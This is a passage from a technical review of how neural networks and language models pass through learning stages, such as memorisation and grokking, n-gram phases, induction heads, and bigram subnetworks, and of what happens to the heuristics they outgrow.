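The first term is the solution's average loss ℓ multiplied by the number of examples. In the second term, λ measures the solution's complexity, which is roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. The first term grows faster than the second as examples accumulate, so accuracy comes to matter more.

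Suppose a general solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than a memorising one, but its λ is lower by 10. The general solution is preferred as long as its saving on complexity exceeds the cost of its extra loss:

| Examples (n) | Cost of extra loss (0.01n) | Saving on complexity (10 ln n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | General |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | General |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
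| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Memorising |

Halving the loss gap to 0.005 delays the switch to about 19,800 examples. Increasing the number of tasks, M, narrows the gap and so delays the switch, because it brings ridge regression closer to the best possible predictions. A larger M should also make memorisation more complex. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of λ did rise with M at first, but levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks had memorised the tasks incompletely.

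The formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and Carroll and colleagues use it only to predict the general pattern. It implies that networks should always end up memorising, but those in the experiments with many tasks did not. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether these networks lacked capacity or training time, or whether gradient descent follows a different principle.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the idea into a quantitative prediction. After N training steps, they give the memorising strategy log odds of

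γN^(1−α)ΔL − C,

where ΔL is its advantage in loss and C its extra penalty for complexity. The power of N reflects the diminishing returns of further training. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data needed to carry out each strategy, and convert the odds into weights for averaging the two strategies' predictions. At log odds of zero, each strategy gets half the weight.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the resulting formula also predicted the outputs of networks trained under other conditions. For linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation. The formula correctly predicted that the time until the switch would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Even with many tasks, their networks slowly drifted towards memorisation, which suggests that some general solutions that appear permanent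 are just very long-lived.

The effect of network size is less consistent. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward layers led to more memorisation, which their formula captures as a smaller penalty for complexity. In Park and colleagues' task, a network four times wider needed 16 times as many chains before it used in-context bigrams. But in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks. Extra width may make memorisation easier while also providing more capacity for both strategies.

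*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether there are two separate strategies. It argues that the general solution is approximately the memorising one with only its lower-degree terms. On this view, a network generalises early because it has not finished fitting the training data, much as the linear network of Saxe and colleagues learned that birds fly before it learned about penguins. Further training would then come closer to building on the general solution than to erasing it. Park and Wurgaft's fitted mixtures can't settle this, because they describe only the outputs.

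### Grokking and the removal of memorised answers

Grokking is a change in the opposite direction. A network first memorises its training examples, and much later it suddenly starts getting new examples right. Memorisation is hardly a simple rule, but it is a strategy that the network adopts early and then abandons, and researchers have followed its removal closely.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of all possible pairs. They worked out that it eventually solved the task with waves, scoring each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

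cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113]

for five values of k, called the key frequencies. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 makes every cosine equal to 1. With equal weights, 7 therefore scores 5, while 8 scores about −2.

To separate the two strategies, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training examples. Memorised answers are not confined to these frequencies, so this excluded loss would stay low if the network still relied on memorisation.

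| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

By the time the network began to do well on new examples, it had already largely switched to the wave-based circuit on the training examples. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when training removed the remaining memorisation, which had been interfering with the network's answers to new examples.

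In the finished network, discarding everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the activity outside the circuit's output directions gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. Something outside the circuit therefore still affected the outputs slightly, but it no longer helped. This is good evidence that the old strategy was erased, since the researchers understood the new strategy well enough to remove it and look for the old one.

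### What weight decay contributes

Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay. The wave-based circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so once it exists, the network can shrink its weights without raising the loss. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after memorisation, training with weight decay approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero, which supports part of this account.

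In grokking, both strategies fit the training data, and the network moves to the simpler one. This differs from the trade-off in linear regression, where the network became more complex but reached a lower loss. Carroll and colleagues note that their main formula does not account for a change like the one in grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measure a circuit's efficiency by how large a score it can produce with weights of a given size. Each additional training example makes memorisation less efficient because the network has to store another answer, while the general circuit can handle new examples without changing. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the general circuit more efficient above it.

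Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the addition problems until they answered perfectly, and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other problems fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicted. The researchers call this ungrokking. The final accuracy depended on the size of the subset but not on the strength of weight decay, which the theory also predicted.

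The theory allows the less efficient circuit to persist in a weakened form. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, its strength can end up at zero or at a small positive value, depending on how quickly a circuit's outputs grow with its weights. Near the critical size, a few networks settled at middling accuracy, as would be expected if both circuits persisted.

Memorisation can also remain because it is still needed to fit the training data. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies arithmetic tasks in which some training labels are wrong, so no general rule fits every example. The paper separates each neuron's weights by frequency into a part for generalisation and a part for memorisation. Removing whole neurons from such a network would not separate the two strategies, because the same neurons contribute to both.

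Weight decay has a clear effect in many experiments, but too much can prevent grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 parameters, 20% grokked without weight decay, 90% with a moderate amount and none with a large amount. The original account is harder to reconcile with modular arithmetic experiments in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), in which networks grokked without weight decay while their weights grew. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases, and suggested that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, but more slowly.

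*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules by how much weight they leave in directions where small changes do not affect the training outputs, which is a more specific measure than the overall size of the weights. In all nine configurations tested, this measure separated the networks that grokked from those that did not. A network could in principle remove the weight in these directions while its weights grew elsewhere, so cleanup may not require the overall size of the weights to shrink.

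Once a general circuit has formed, it may persist without weight decay. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), turning off weight decay after a network had grokked a bracket task reduced accuracy by only 0.009. However, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that grokked and then stopped generalising after very long training on the same data.

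### Returning through training or with unchanged parameters

Ungrokking does not show that memorised answers were hidden in the network all along, because further training changes the parameters and could create those answers from scratch. The networks may not have memorised much beforehand, because Varma and colleagues first trained them on the full set of problems, and Nanda and colleagues had found that with enough data, networks learn the training examples and new examples at the same time. One could test for a remnant by comparing how quickly two networks memorise the subset when training resumes, if both generalise equally well but only one had memorised it before.

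In-context learning can also return with further training. When Singh and colleagues added feedforward layers to their two-layer transformer and used only five images of each character, in-context learning faded and later re-emerged without any change to the data. Because the parameters kept changing, training may have restored old components or formed new ones.

If a strategy returns without any change to the parameters, it must still have been present in some form. While in-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted, a single checkpoint could lean towards the memorised label when it conflicted with the label in the sequence, yet still copy from the sequence when the labels were new. Later, in-context learning failed on new labels too, so those inputs no longer revealed it. Putting back the first layer from an earlier checkpoint restored it, but this replaced the missing part, so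 it shows only that the second layer had remained compatible with the earlier first layer.

Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss also tests a network without changing its parameters, and after cleanup the memorised answers did not reappear even on the training examples. Such a test can therefore fail to detect a strategy in a finished network, yet the strategy can reappear with further training on data that favour it.

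## Language models followed through pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers follow this phase by choosing a few predictors they can calculate from the training corpus and measuring how closely each checkpoint matches them.

### The first n-gram stages

Chang and Bergen compared four models, ranging from 37 million to 109 million parameters, with unigram and bigram predictors. Two were transformers and two were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. After the unigram and bigram stages, the predictions of all four models became less similar to those of both predictors.

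The unigram stage was visible even in single words. A model that gives every token the same probability has a surprisal of 14.9 bits on each one. A rare word like "lollipop" occurs less often than this uniform probability implies, so learning its true frequency raises its surprisal. One of the LSTMs got worse at predicting "lollipop" early in training, which general improvement alone would not explain.

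The bigram stage was more surprising in the transformers than in the LSTMs. An LSTM always processes the previous token just before it makes a prediction, but these transformers started training with no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens. Chang and Bergen suggest that the stages may result from the task of predicting text, regardless of the architecture.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five transformers with 124 million parameters each and saved 222 checkpoints per model. The models' surprisals were most similar to the unigram predictor's around step 1,000, and then to those of the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram predictors, in that order.

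The text the models generated changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the passages contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly produced coherent sentences. The sampling method exaggerated the early repetition by favouring likely tokens. A token 1.33 times as probable as another came up 2.6 times as often.

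Surprisal on individual tokens often rose or fell abruptly, and at similar points in all five runs, even though each run had different initial weights and a different order of training data. The text the models were processing at that moment therefore can't explain the abrupt changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model has to reach a certain state before it can learn some things, but their data don't show what that state is.

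Predictions for some tokens also got worse when the models left the unigram stage. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them but that the models seemed to have learned unusually early. For 89% of these, surprisal was lowest in the first 1,000 steps and later rose by more than 2.5 bits. Unlike the unigram rule, the later rules use context, so they lower a word's probability where it is unlikely to appear. Surprisal for almost all of these tokens stayed close to chance throughout, so even the early predictions were not good.

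### When copying appears

N-gram statistics of the corpus help predict any text, but a model also has to learn to use information specific to the current text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how this ability, called in-context learning, developed in 34 transformers of different sizes. They measured it by how much lower the average loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there.

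Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which can't form the usual copying circuit, showed neither change.

Copying also introduced new errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the transition, the loss on "Potter" rose because the model predicted "Dursley" instead. The loss on the last part of "Dursleys" fell because that sequence of tokens had occurred before. Copying is thus a heuristic too, and in Dahiya and Blondin's experiments with names, other heads later counteracted it.

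In small transformers without feedforward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations and only about 15 checkpoints for comparing the timing. They acknowledge that something else could have caused both changes, such as the models learning at that point to combine information across layers. The constant difference of 0.4 nats also doesn't mean that the mechanism stayed the same.

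Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that language models depend less on induction heads for a task once the models have memorised the task in their weights, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues in *Position*.

The transition does not always take billions of tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters and also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form is approximately

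U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. With larger batches, the transition therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens.

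The transition is hard to study in many open models because their first checkpoints come too late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads have probably already formed. Pythia was the only public model family they found with early enough checkpoints.

They also used artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics to test which kinds of repetition lead to copying. Copying depended on how often a word reappears, as when "met" occurs a second time, and on how reliably the same word follows it again.

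Induction heads formed when words reappeared 10% of the time and the same word followed in 90% of those cases. They did not form when words reappeared 90% of the time and the same word followed in 10% of those cases, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. A model apparently learns to copy when copying is usually right, even if chances to copy are fairly rare.

In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues made each word independent of the previous one, apart from the repetitions they added. Even with both percentages at 90%, the models developed no induction heads by the main measure, though other measures showed some copying. Copying might therefore benefit from word-pair patterns in the corpus, but it doesn't always require them. Edelman and colleagues' transformers developed induction circuits even though every sequence came from a new Markov chain and corpus statistics were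 useless.

### The same phases in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues conducted the broadest study of n-gram stages so far, analysing 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including the Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2. They also trained 18 smaller models, six each of three architectures: a transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which updates a compact internal state as it processes text. The three architectures received the same text in the same order.

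The models were tested on words from about 78,000 sentences that were not in the training data. Every model's log-probabilities correlated most strongly with unigrams at first, then with progressively longer n-grams, up to 5-grams. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the three new architectures' predictions was at least 0.93. The sequence can't depend on transformer attention heads, because it also appeared in RWKV and Mamba, which don't use them.

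Because n-gram predictors overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression at each checkpoint to separate their effects:

log P(w) ≈ b₀ + b₁ log P₁(w) + b₂ log P₅(w) + b₃s(w).

P is the language model's probability for the word w, P₁ is the word's overall frequency, and P₅ is its probability given the four preceding words. The last term, s, uses vectors from a separate system to measure how similar the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. In a sentence about a lake, for example, "boat" would score higher than "tax". Each coefficient estimates the effect of one heuristic with the other two held constant.

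| Phase | Word frequency | 5-gram probability | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to its peak | Falls slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips slightly in some analyses |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

Every model went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. The phases generally began earlier in the larger Pythia models, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller one.

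Early in training, when the frequency effect peaked and the models did little more than follow word frequency, the three heuristics together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities. The share later fell, but never below half, even in the largest models. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models as they also pulled ahead on standard benchmarks, which suggests that they had begun to use information that the three heuristics don't capture.

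Any good predictor of English will agree with n-grams much of the time, however it works, because common words and phrases are also common in the test sentences. The remaining half therefore does not mean that half of a finished model's computation consists of heuristics.

### What a correlation can miss

Word frequency kept a positive coefficient to the end of training. If "fish" and "trout" are equally likely after the same four words, but "fish" is much more common overall, the regression implies that the models will tend to give "fish" the higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models overweight frequency, which would mean that the earliest heuristic still contributes to their predictions.

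The positive coefficient could also reflect a useful adjustment. Most runs of five words are rare, so their corpus counts are unreliable, and a model can improve its predictions by also using each word's overall frequency. The small transformers of D'Angelo and colleagues combined estimates in a similar way and made nearly optimal predictions. One could distinguish such an adjustment from a leftover bias by fitting the same regression to the words that actually occurred and checking whether frequency has a larger weight in the model's predictions than in the text.

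Correlations also ignore scale. If a model doubled every log-probability that a bigram predictor assigns, the two would correlate perfectly, even though a word with a probability of 1/4 under the bigram predictor would have 1/16 under the model. KL divergence would detect this difference. But Chang and colleagues warn that a model can reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different methods.

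The order of the phases is also weak evidence that one depends on another. Bigrams could peak before trigrams simply because there are far fewer of them to learn and each occurs more often.

### Text that contains only n-gram patterns

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models more directly, on text with no structure beyond n-grams. They connected this test to their image experiments by proving that n-gram frequencies are moments once tokens are written as numbers.

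Suppose a vocabulary contains only "met", encoded as (1, 0), and "her", encoded as (0, 1). The text "met her" is then (1, 0, 0, 1). The product of the first and last numbers is 1 for "met her" and 0 for every other two-word text, so its average over all the texts is the frequency of "met her". Similarly, averages of single numbers give the frequencies of single words, and averages of products of three numbers give the frequencies of three-word combinations.

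Language models turn tokens into embeddings instead of lists of zeros and ones. A second theorem shows that if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to length k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k. In the theorems, n-grams also include combinations of words with gaps between them, such as "the ... dog", which the experiments left out.

Belrose and colleagues generated sequences of about 2,000 tokens using unigram or bigram frequencies from Pythia's training corpus. A predictor using the same frequencies that generated each text would have an average loss of 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text.

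The Pythia models' loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. It rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. On trigram text the loss only plateaued at around the time of the rise, and on 4-gram text it never rose. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

The rise is expected if the model has started to use longer contexts. In ordinary text, "the United States of" strongly suggests that "America" comes next, but in bigram text the next word depends only on "of", so the earlier words are misleading. The image classifiers showed a similar decline on simplified data but no general recovery like this one.

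Belrose and colleagues think in-context learning caused the recovery. From a long sequence, a model could infer that only word pairs matter in it, or estimate some of the frequencies. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss early in training was about the same at every position. At later checkpoints it decreased along the sequence, as it would if the model were adapting to the text.

This evidence is only correlational and comes from six checkpoints. Some adaptation to unigram text was visible by step 1,000, but adaptation to bigram text appeared only after step 8,000, well after the loss had started to fall again. In-context learning may therefore explain the later part of the recovery on bigram text better than its beginning.

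Induction heads alone are also unlikely to explain the recovery. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that these heads start to form in Pythia at around step 390, when the loss on n-gram text was still rising. In unigram text, the word that followed "met" last time is no more likely than usual to follow it again, so simple copying might even have contributed to the rise.

### Do larger models keep n-gram rules or leave them behind?

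Late in training, the loss of the smaller Pythia models on n-gram text rose again, while that of the larger models mostly did not. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models first learn n-gram features, which more sophisticated features later eclipse, and that larger models have enough capacity to retain both. Michaelov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. As training continued, the larger models' predictions moved further from low-order n-grams, while the smaller models' predictions stayed closer to them.

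The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of text. Belrose and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text in which only n-grams are useful. Michaelov and colleagues measured how closely a model's predictions follow n-grams in ordinary text, where better information is available. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart could predict "America" in a news article and still rely on word pairs in a meaningless sequence.

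Belrose and colleagues calculated KL divergences between the Pythia models and n-gram predictors, and Michaelov and colleagues note that these divergences show a pattern similar to their own correlations. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to interpret good performance on n-gram text.

That performance probably requires some stored knowledge of word pairs, because a sequence of 2,000 tokens contains too few examples of most pairs for a model to estimate their frequencies by counting. But a larger model's advantage does not have to come from storing more. Small and large models could store the same bigram statistics, with the large ones better at detecting when to use them. A small model might mix n-gram and longer-range predictions in roughly the same proportions everywhere, which would keep its predictions close to those of an n-gram model on ordinary text but make them worse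 on text that has only n-gram structure.

Comparing the models at different positions in the n-gram sequences would help decide between these explanations. If the larger models do better only towards the end, their advantage comes from adapting to the text. If they already do better near the beginning, when they have had little chance to adapt, retention becomes more plausible. Neither result would identify the components responsible, though other researchers have found small bigram circuits in trained Pythia models.

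### Stages hidden in the average loss

N-gram stages and induction heads are easy to notice because they affect a large share of all tokens, but changes that affect only a few kinds of sentence barely change the average loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that these narrower changes happen throughout training and that the average hides them, because many sudden drops at different times add up to a smooth curve.

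Looking at tokens one by one is not always enough, because predicting a single token can require several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's change in loss between different directions in the space of parameters. To a first approximation, the part due to a direction b is

⟨b, ∇L⟩ × ⟨b, Δθ⟩,

which is the slope of the token's loss in that direction multiplied by how far the parameters moved along it. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move by 0.1, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.2. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It uses directions in which the loss curves sharply, and then groups tokens whose losses change at the same time along the same direction.

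They first tested the method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the cases that require carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, that figure rose to 97%. About 36% of the new groups also showed an abrupt change after the average loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

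The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. Its groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One direction separated noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Loss rose in one of these two groups when it fell in the other, as would happen if the same parameter change helped with one construction and hurt with the other.

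These results provide little evidence about which rules the model abandoned. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the tokens whose loss along it had risen by the end of training, which removed more than half of the tokens on average. They wanted to find what the model learned, but an abandoned heuristic would show up among the discarded tokens. They also chose the final descriptions of the groups by hand. Applying the method to larger models would be difficult because it needs closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations of curvature.

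The uneven shape of the loss landscape may help explain why changes come at different times. Ma and colleagues (2022), cited by Kangaslahti and colleagues, attribute one early transition to structure at several scales, which makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. They trace this structure partly to data in which some patterns are far more common than others.

For grammar, there is evidence that one stage depends on another. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe 2024 experiments in which Angelica Chen and colleagues found that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammatical abilities improve. By changing when this representation formed, they confirmed that it causes the later improvement. The n-gram studies can't establish a similar dependence for bigrams and trigrams, because they observed the order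 of the stages without changing it.

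## Searching trained models for the heuristics they outgrew

A language model's outputs show roughly when it stopped following the bigram rule, but not what happened to the parameters that produced its bigram predictions. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for a small set of parameters that makes bigram predictions when almost all the others are set to zero.

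### Learning which parameters to keep

The search leaves the model's parameters as they are and learns a mask, which multiplies each parameter by a number between 0 and 1. Every mask value starts at one half and is calculated from an adjustable number m as

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)).

The temperature T shrinks slightly at every step. If m is 0.5, the mask value is 0.62 when T is 1 and rises to 0.99 after about 2,300 steps, when T has fallen to 0.1. Mask values therefore end up close to 0 or 1, so each parameter is either left out or kept.

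The search adjusts the mask to minimise

cross-entropy with the bigram predictor + λ × average mask value.

The average mask value is roughly the fraction of parameters that the mask keeps. If λ is 100, keeping 1% of them adds 1 to the loss and keeping 0.1% adds 0.1, so a parameter stays only if it improves the bigram predictions enough to offset the penalty. With no penalty, most searches kept about half the parameters, because most parameters made little difference to the predictions.

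The mask does not cover the embeddings, the normalisation parameters or the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. In Pythia 1B, that leaves about 200 million of the billion parameters outside the search.

### A small set of parameters that predicts like a bigram model

Chang and Bergen searched for subnetworks in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters, and compared each subnetwork's surprisal on individual tokens with that of a bigram predictor. The best subnetwork in each model had a correlation of between 0.96 and 0.99 with the bigram predictor, compared with between 0.58 and 0.74 for the full models.

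The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million parameters regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those searched, reached a correlation of 0.959. This subnetwork produces text that reads like bigram text, with phrases such as "the best way to the same time".

More of the subnetwork's parameters were in the first feedforward layer than in any other. Chang and Bergen think this is because the model converts its representation of the current token into one of the next token early in the network. To measure this conversion, they fitted linear maps from each layer's activity to the model's input and to its final internal state, and calculated how much each map rotated the activity. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the typical rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final state from 71 to 46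 degrees. The bigram subnetworks varied in how closely they reproduced this shift, but always did so much better than random subnetworks of the same size.

In searches at earlier checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the bigram predictor best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had most resembled it. The model apparently kept learning word-pair statistics while its predictions were moving away from them.

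After that, the bigram rule took more parameters to reproduce. A subnetwork of 500,000 parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. The subnetwork also spread into more layers, including attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training adapted some of its parameters to more nuanced predictions.

### From rule to component

Removing the bigram subnetwork badly damaged the trained models. GPT-2 large, for example, produced only line breaks. Removing a random set of parameters, with as many in each layer as the subnetwork had, made almost no difference.

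This is strong evidence against a dormant bigram rule. If other components cancelled the rule on ordinary text, removing it should have barely changed ordinary predictions. The damage also seems too great for a rule whose scores the model adds to those from copying and other strategies. Removing such a rule would have made the model worse at predicting common word pairs, but it could still have copied a name from earlier in the text.

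The collapse fits better with a model that has built on the bigram rule. On this view, the early layers still compute which tokens usually follow the current one, and later layers use the result to make predictions that depend on more of the context. Chang and Bergen, however, do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at any particular layer.

They also searched for small subnetworks that imitate the full model as closely as possible. In Pythia 1B, one such subnetwork, with 0.93% of the model's parameters, contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The smallest of these subnetworks' predictions were closer to a bigram model's than to the full model's, so the full model's predictions seem to depend most on word pairs.

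### Can the search create what it finds?

A mask can also produce behaviour that the original network never had. Suppose a unit adds up four random weights, 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7, to get 0.1. A search for a mask that gives 0.5 can keep the first two weights and drop the rest. Four weights allow 16 masks, and 20 weights allow more than a million. With 805 million parameters to choose from, a search might assemble a bigram predictor out of weights that had nothing to do with bigrams.

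Chang and Bergen tested this by running the search on versions of Pythia 1B with random parameters.

| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings and output matrix | 0.986 |
| Entirely random | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings and output matrix, all layers removed | 0.628 |

Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore very weak evidence that training stored the rule in the layers. Much of the information is in the embeddings and the output matrix, and a subnetwork of random layers can connect the two. The concentration in the first feedforward layer is also weak evidence, because it appears in random networks too. But the searches in the table had no size penalty, so they don't show whether random layers could do as well with only 0.17% of the parameters.

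In reply, Chang and Bergen point to the damage from ablation, the overlap with the pruned models and the shift in the first layer. Ablation is the best of these arguments, since removing parameters that the search had picked by chance from unimportant weights should do about as little damage as removing a random set. The overlap is less convincing because the smallest pruned models also behave like bigram predictors, so the two searches had similar targets.

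Even the ablation result may not be specific to bigrams. The random sets matched the subnetwork in size and location, but not necessarily in how strongly each parameter affects the model, and the search may favour influential parameters whatever the target rule. One could check this by searching the same model for a rule it never learned, such as bigram statistics with the vocabulary scrambled, and then removing the subnetwork found. If this damaged the model as much, the original ablation would be little evidence about bigrams in particular.

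### Old heads that the new strategy needs

Searching for whole components leaves less room for this kind of construction, so *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) removes entire attention heads and feedforward layers. It studies BERT, an older language model with 144 attention heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

A model can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences share many words. That heuristic fails when the second sentence swaps the roles in the first, as in "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on misleading pairs like this one rose much later.

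The researchers ran 12 searches for subnetworks with 70% of the components removed. These still classified about 75% of ordinary pairs correctly but got almost all the misleading ones wrong. With half of the components removed, accuracy on ordinary pairs was within three percentage points of the full model's, but accuracy on one type of misleading pair ranged from 4% to 50%. Subnetworks of the same model can thus give similar answers on familiar inputs but follow very different rules on others.

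Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, though even one would almost never do so by chance. They also appeared in subnetworks from the checkpoint just before BERT began to handle misleading pairs. Four of them attended to words that occur in both sentences, as the overlap heuristic requires. Bhaskar and colleagues called the nine heads the heuristic core and removed some of them from the full model.

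| Heads removed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on pairs with swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One, in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three, in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing these heads made BERT follow the heuristic more. With three of them gone, it judged in about 96% of the swapped pairs that the second sentence followed from the first. To notice a swap, a model first has to recognise that the same words occur in both sentences, so the heads that learned to handle misleading pairs probably depend on the ones that detect overlap. Other parts of BERT must also favour the wrong answer, since BERT still gave it without these three heads.

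This is clearer evidence than the bigram ablations that a newer strategy builds on an old heuristic, because the damage was concentrated on the inputs that need the newer strategy. The result also differs from grokking, in which a compact general circuit replaces memorisation, because the smallest subnetwork that could match BERT's accuracy on misleading pairs grew as BERT learned to handle them.

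Five of the core's nine heads were also among the eight that every subnetwork shared when the researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. This suggests that pretraining had already taught these heads to detect repeated words. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalise differently.

### Induction heads that take on other functions

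Some attention heads lose their early function. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals, and it can't copy "Cairo" from the prompt.

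To identify function-vector heads, the researchers average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then insert this average into a prompt whose example answers are in the wrong order. If the model becomes more likely to give the right answer, the head's output must have carried information about the task.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and lost that behaviour as the new one developed. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

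Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, and score lower on induction tests as their attention spreads over more functions. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still did serious damage.

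Some induction heads change function during training, but others remain induction heads to the end. Copying becomes less important for some tasks while still contributing to others. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads affected performance on tasks like the capitals example about as little as removing random heads. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing them reduced the benefit of a longer context for predicting ordinary text more than removing function-vector heads did.

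*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether induction is a necessary stepping stone by training a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text while leaving out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier word pair. This removed 32% of the tokens from the loss and eliminated most of the reason to learn to copy.

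After 5,000 steps, this model could continue a repeated random sequence in only 13% of cases, compared with 94% for a normally trained one. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference. Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model.

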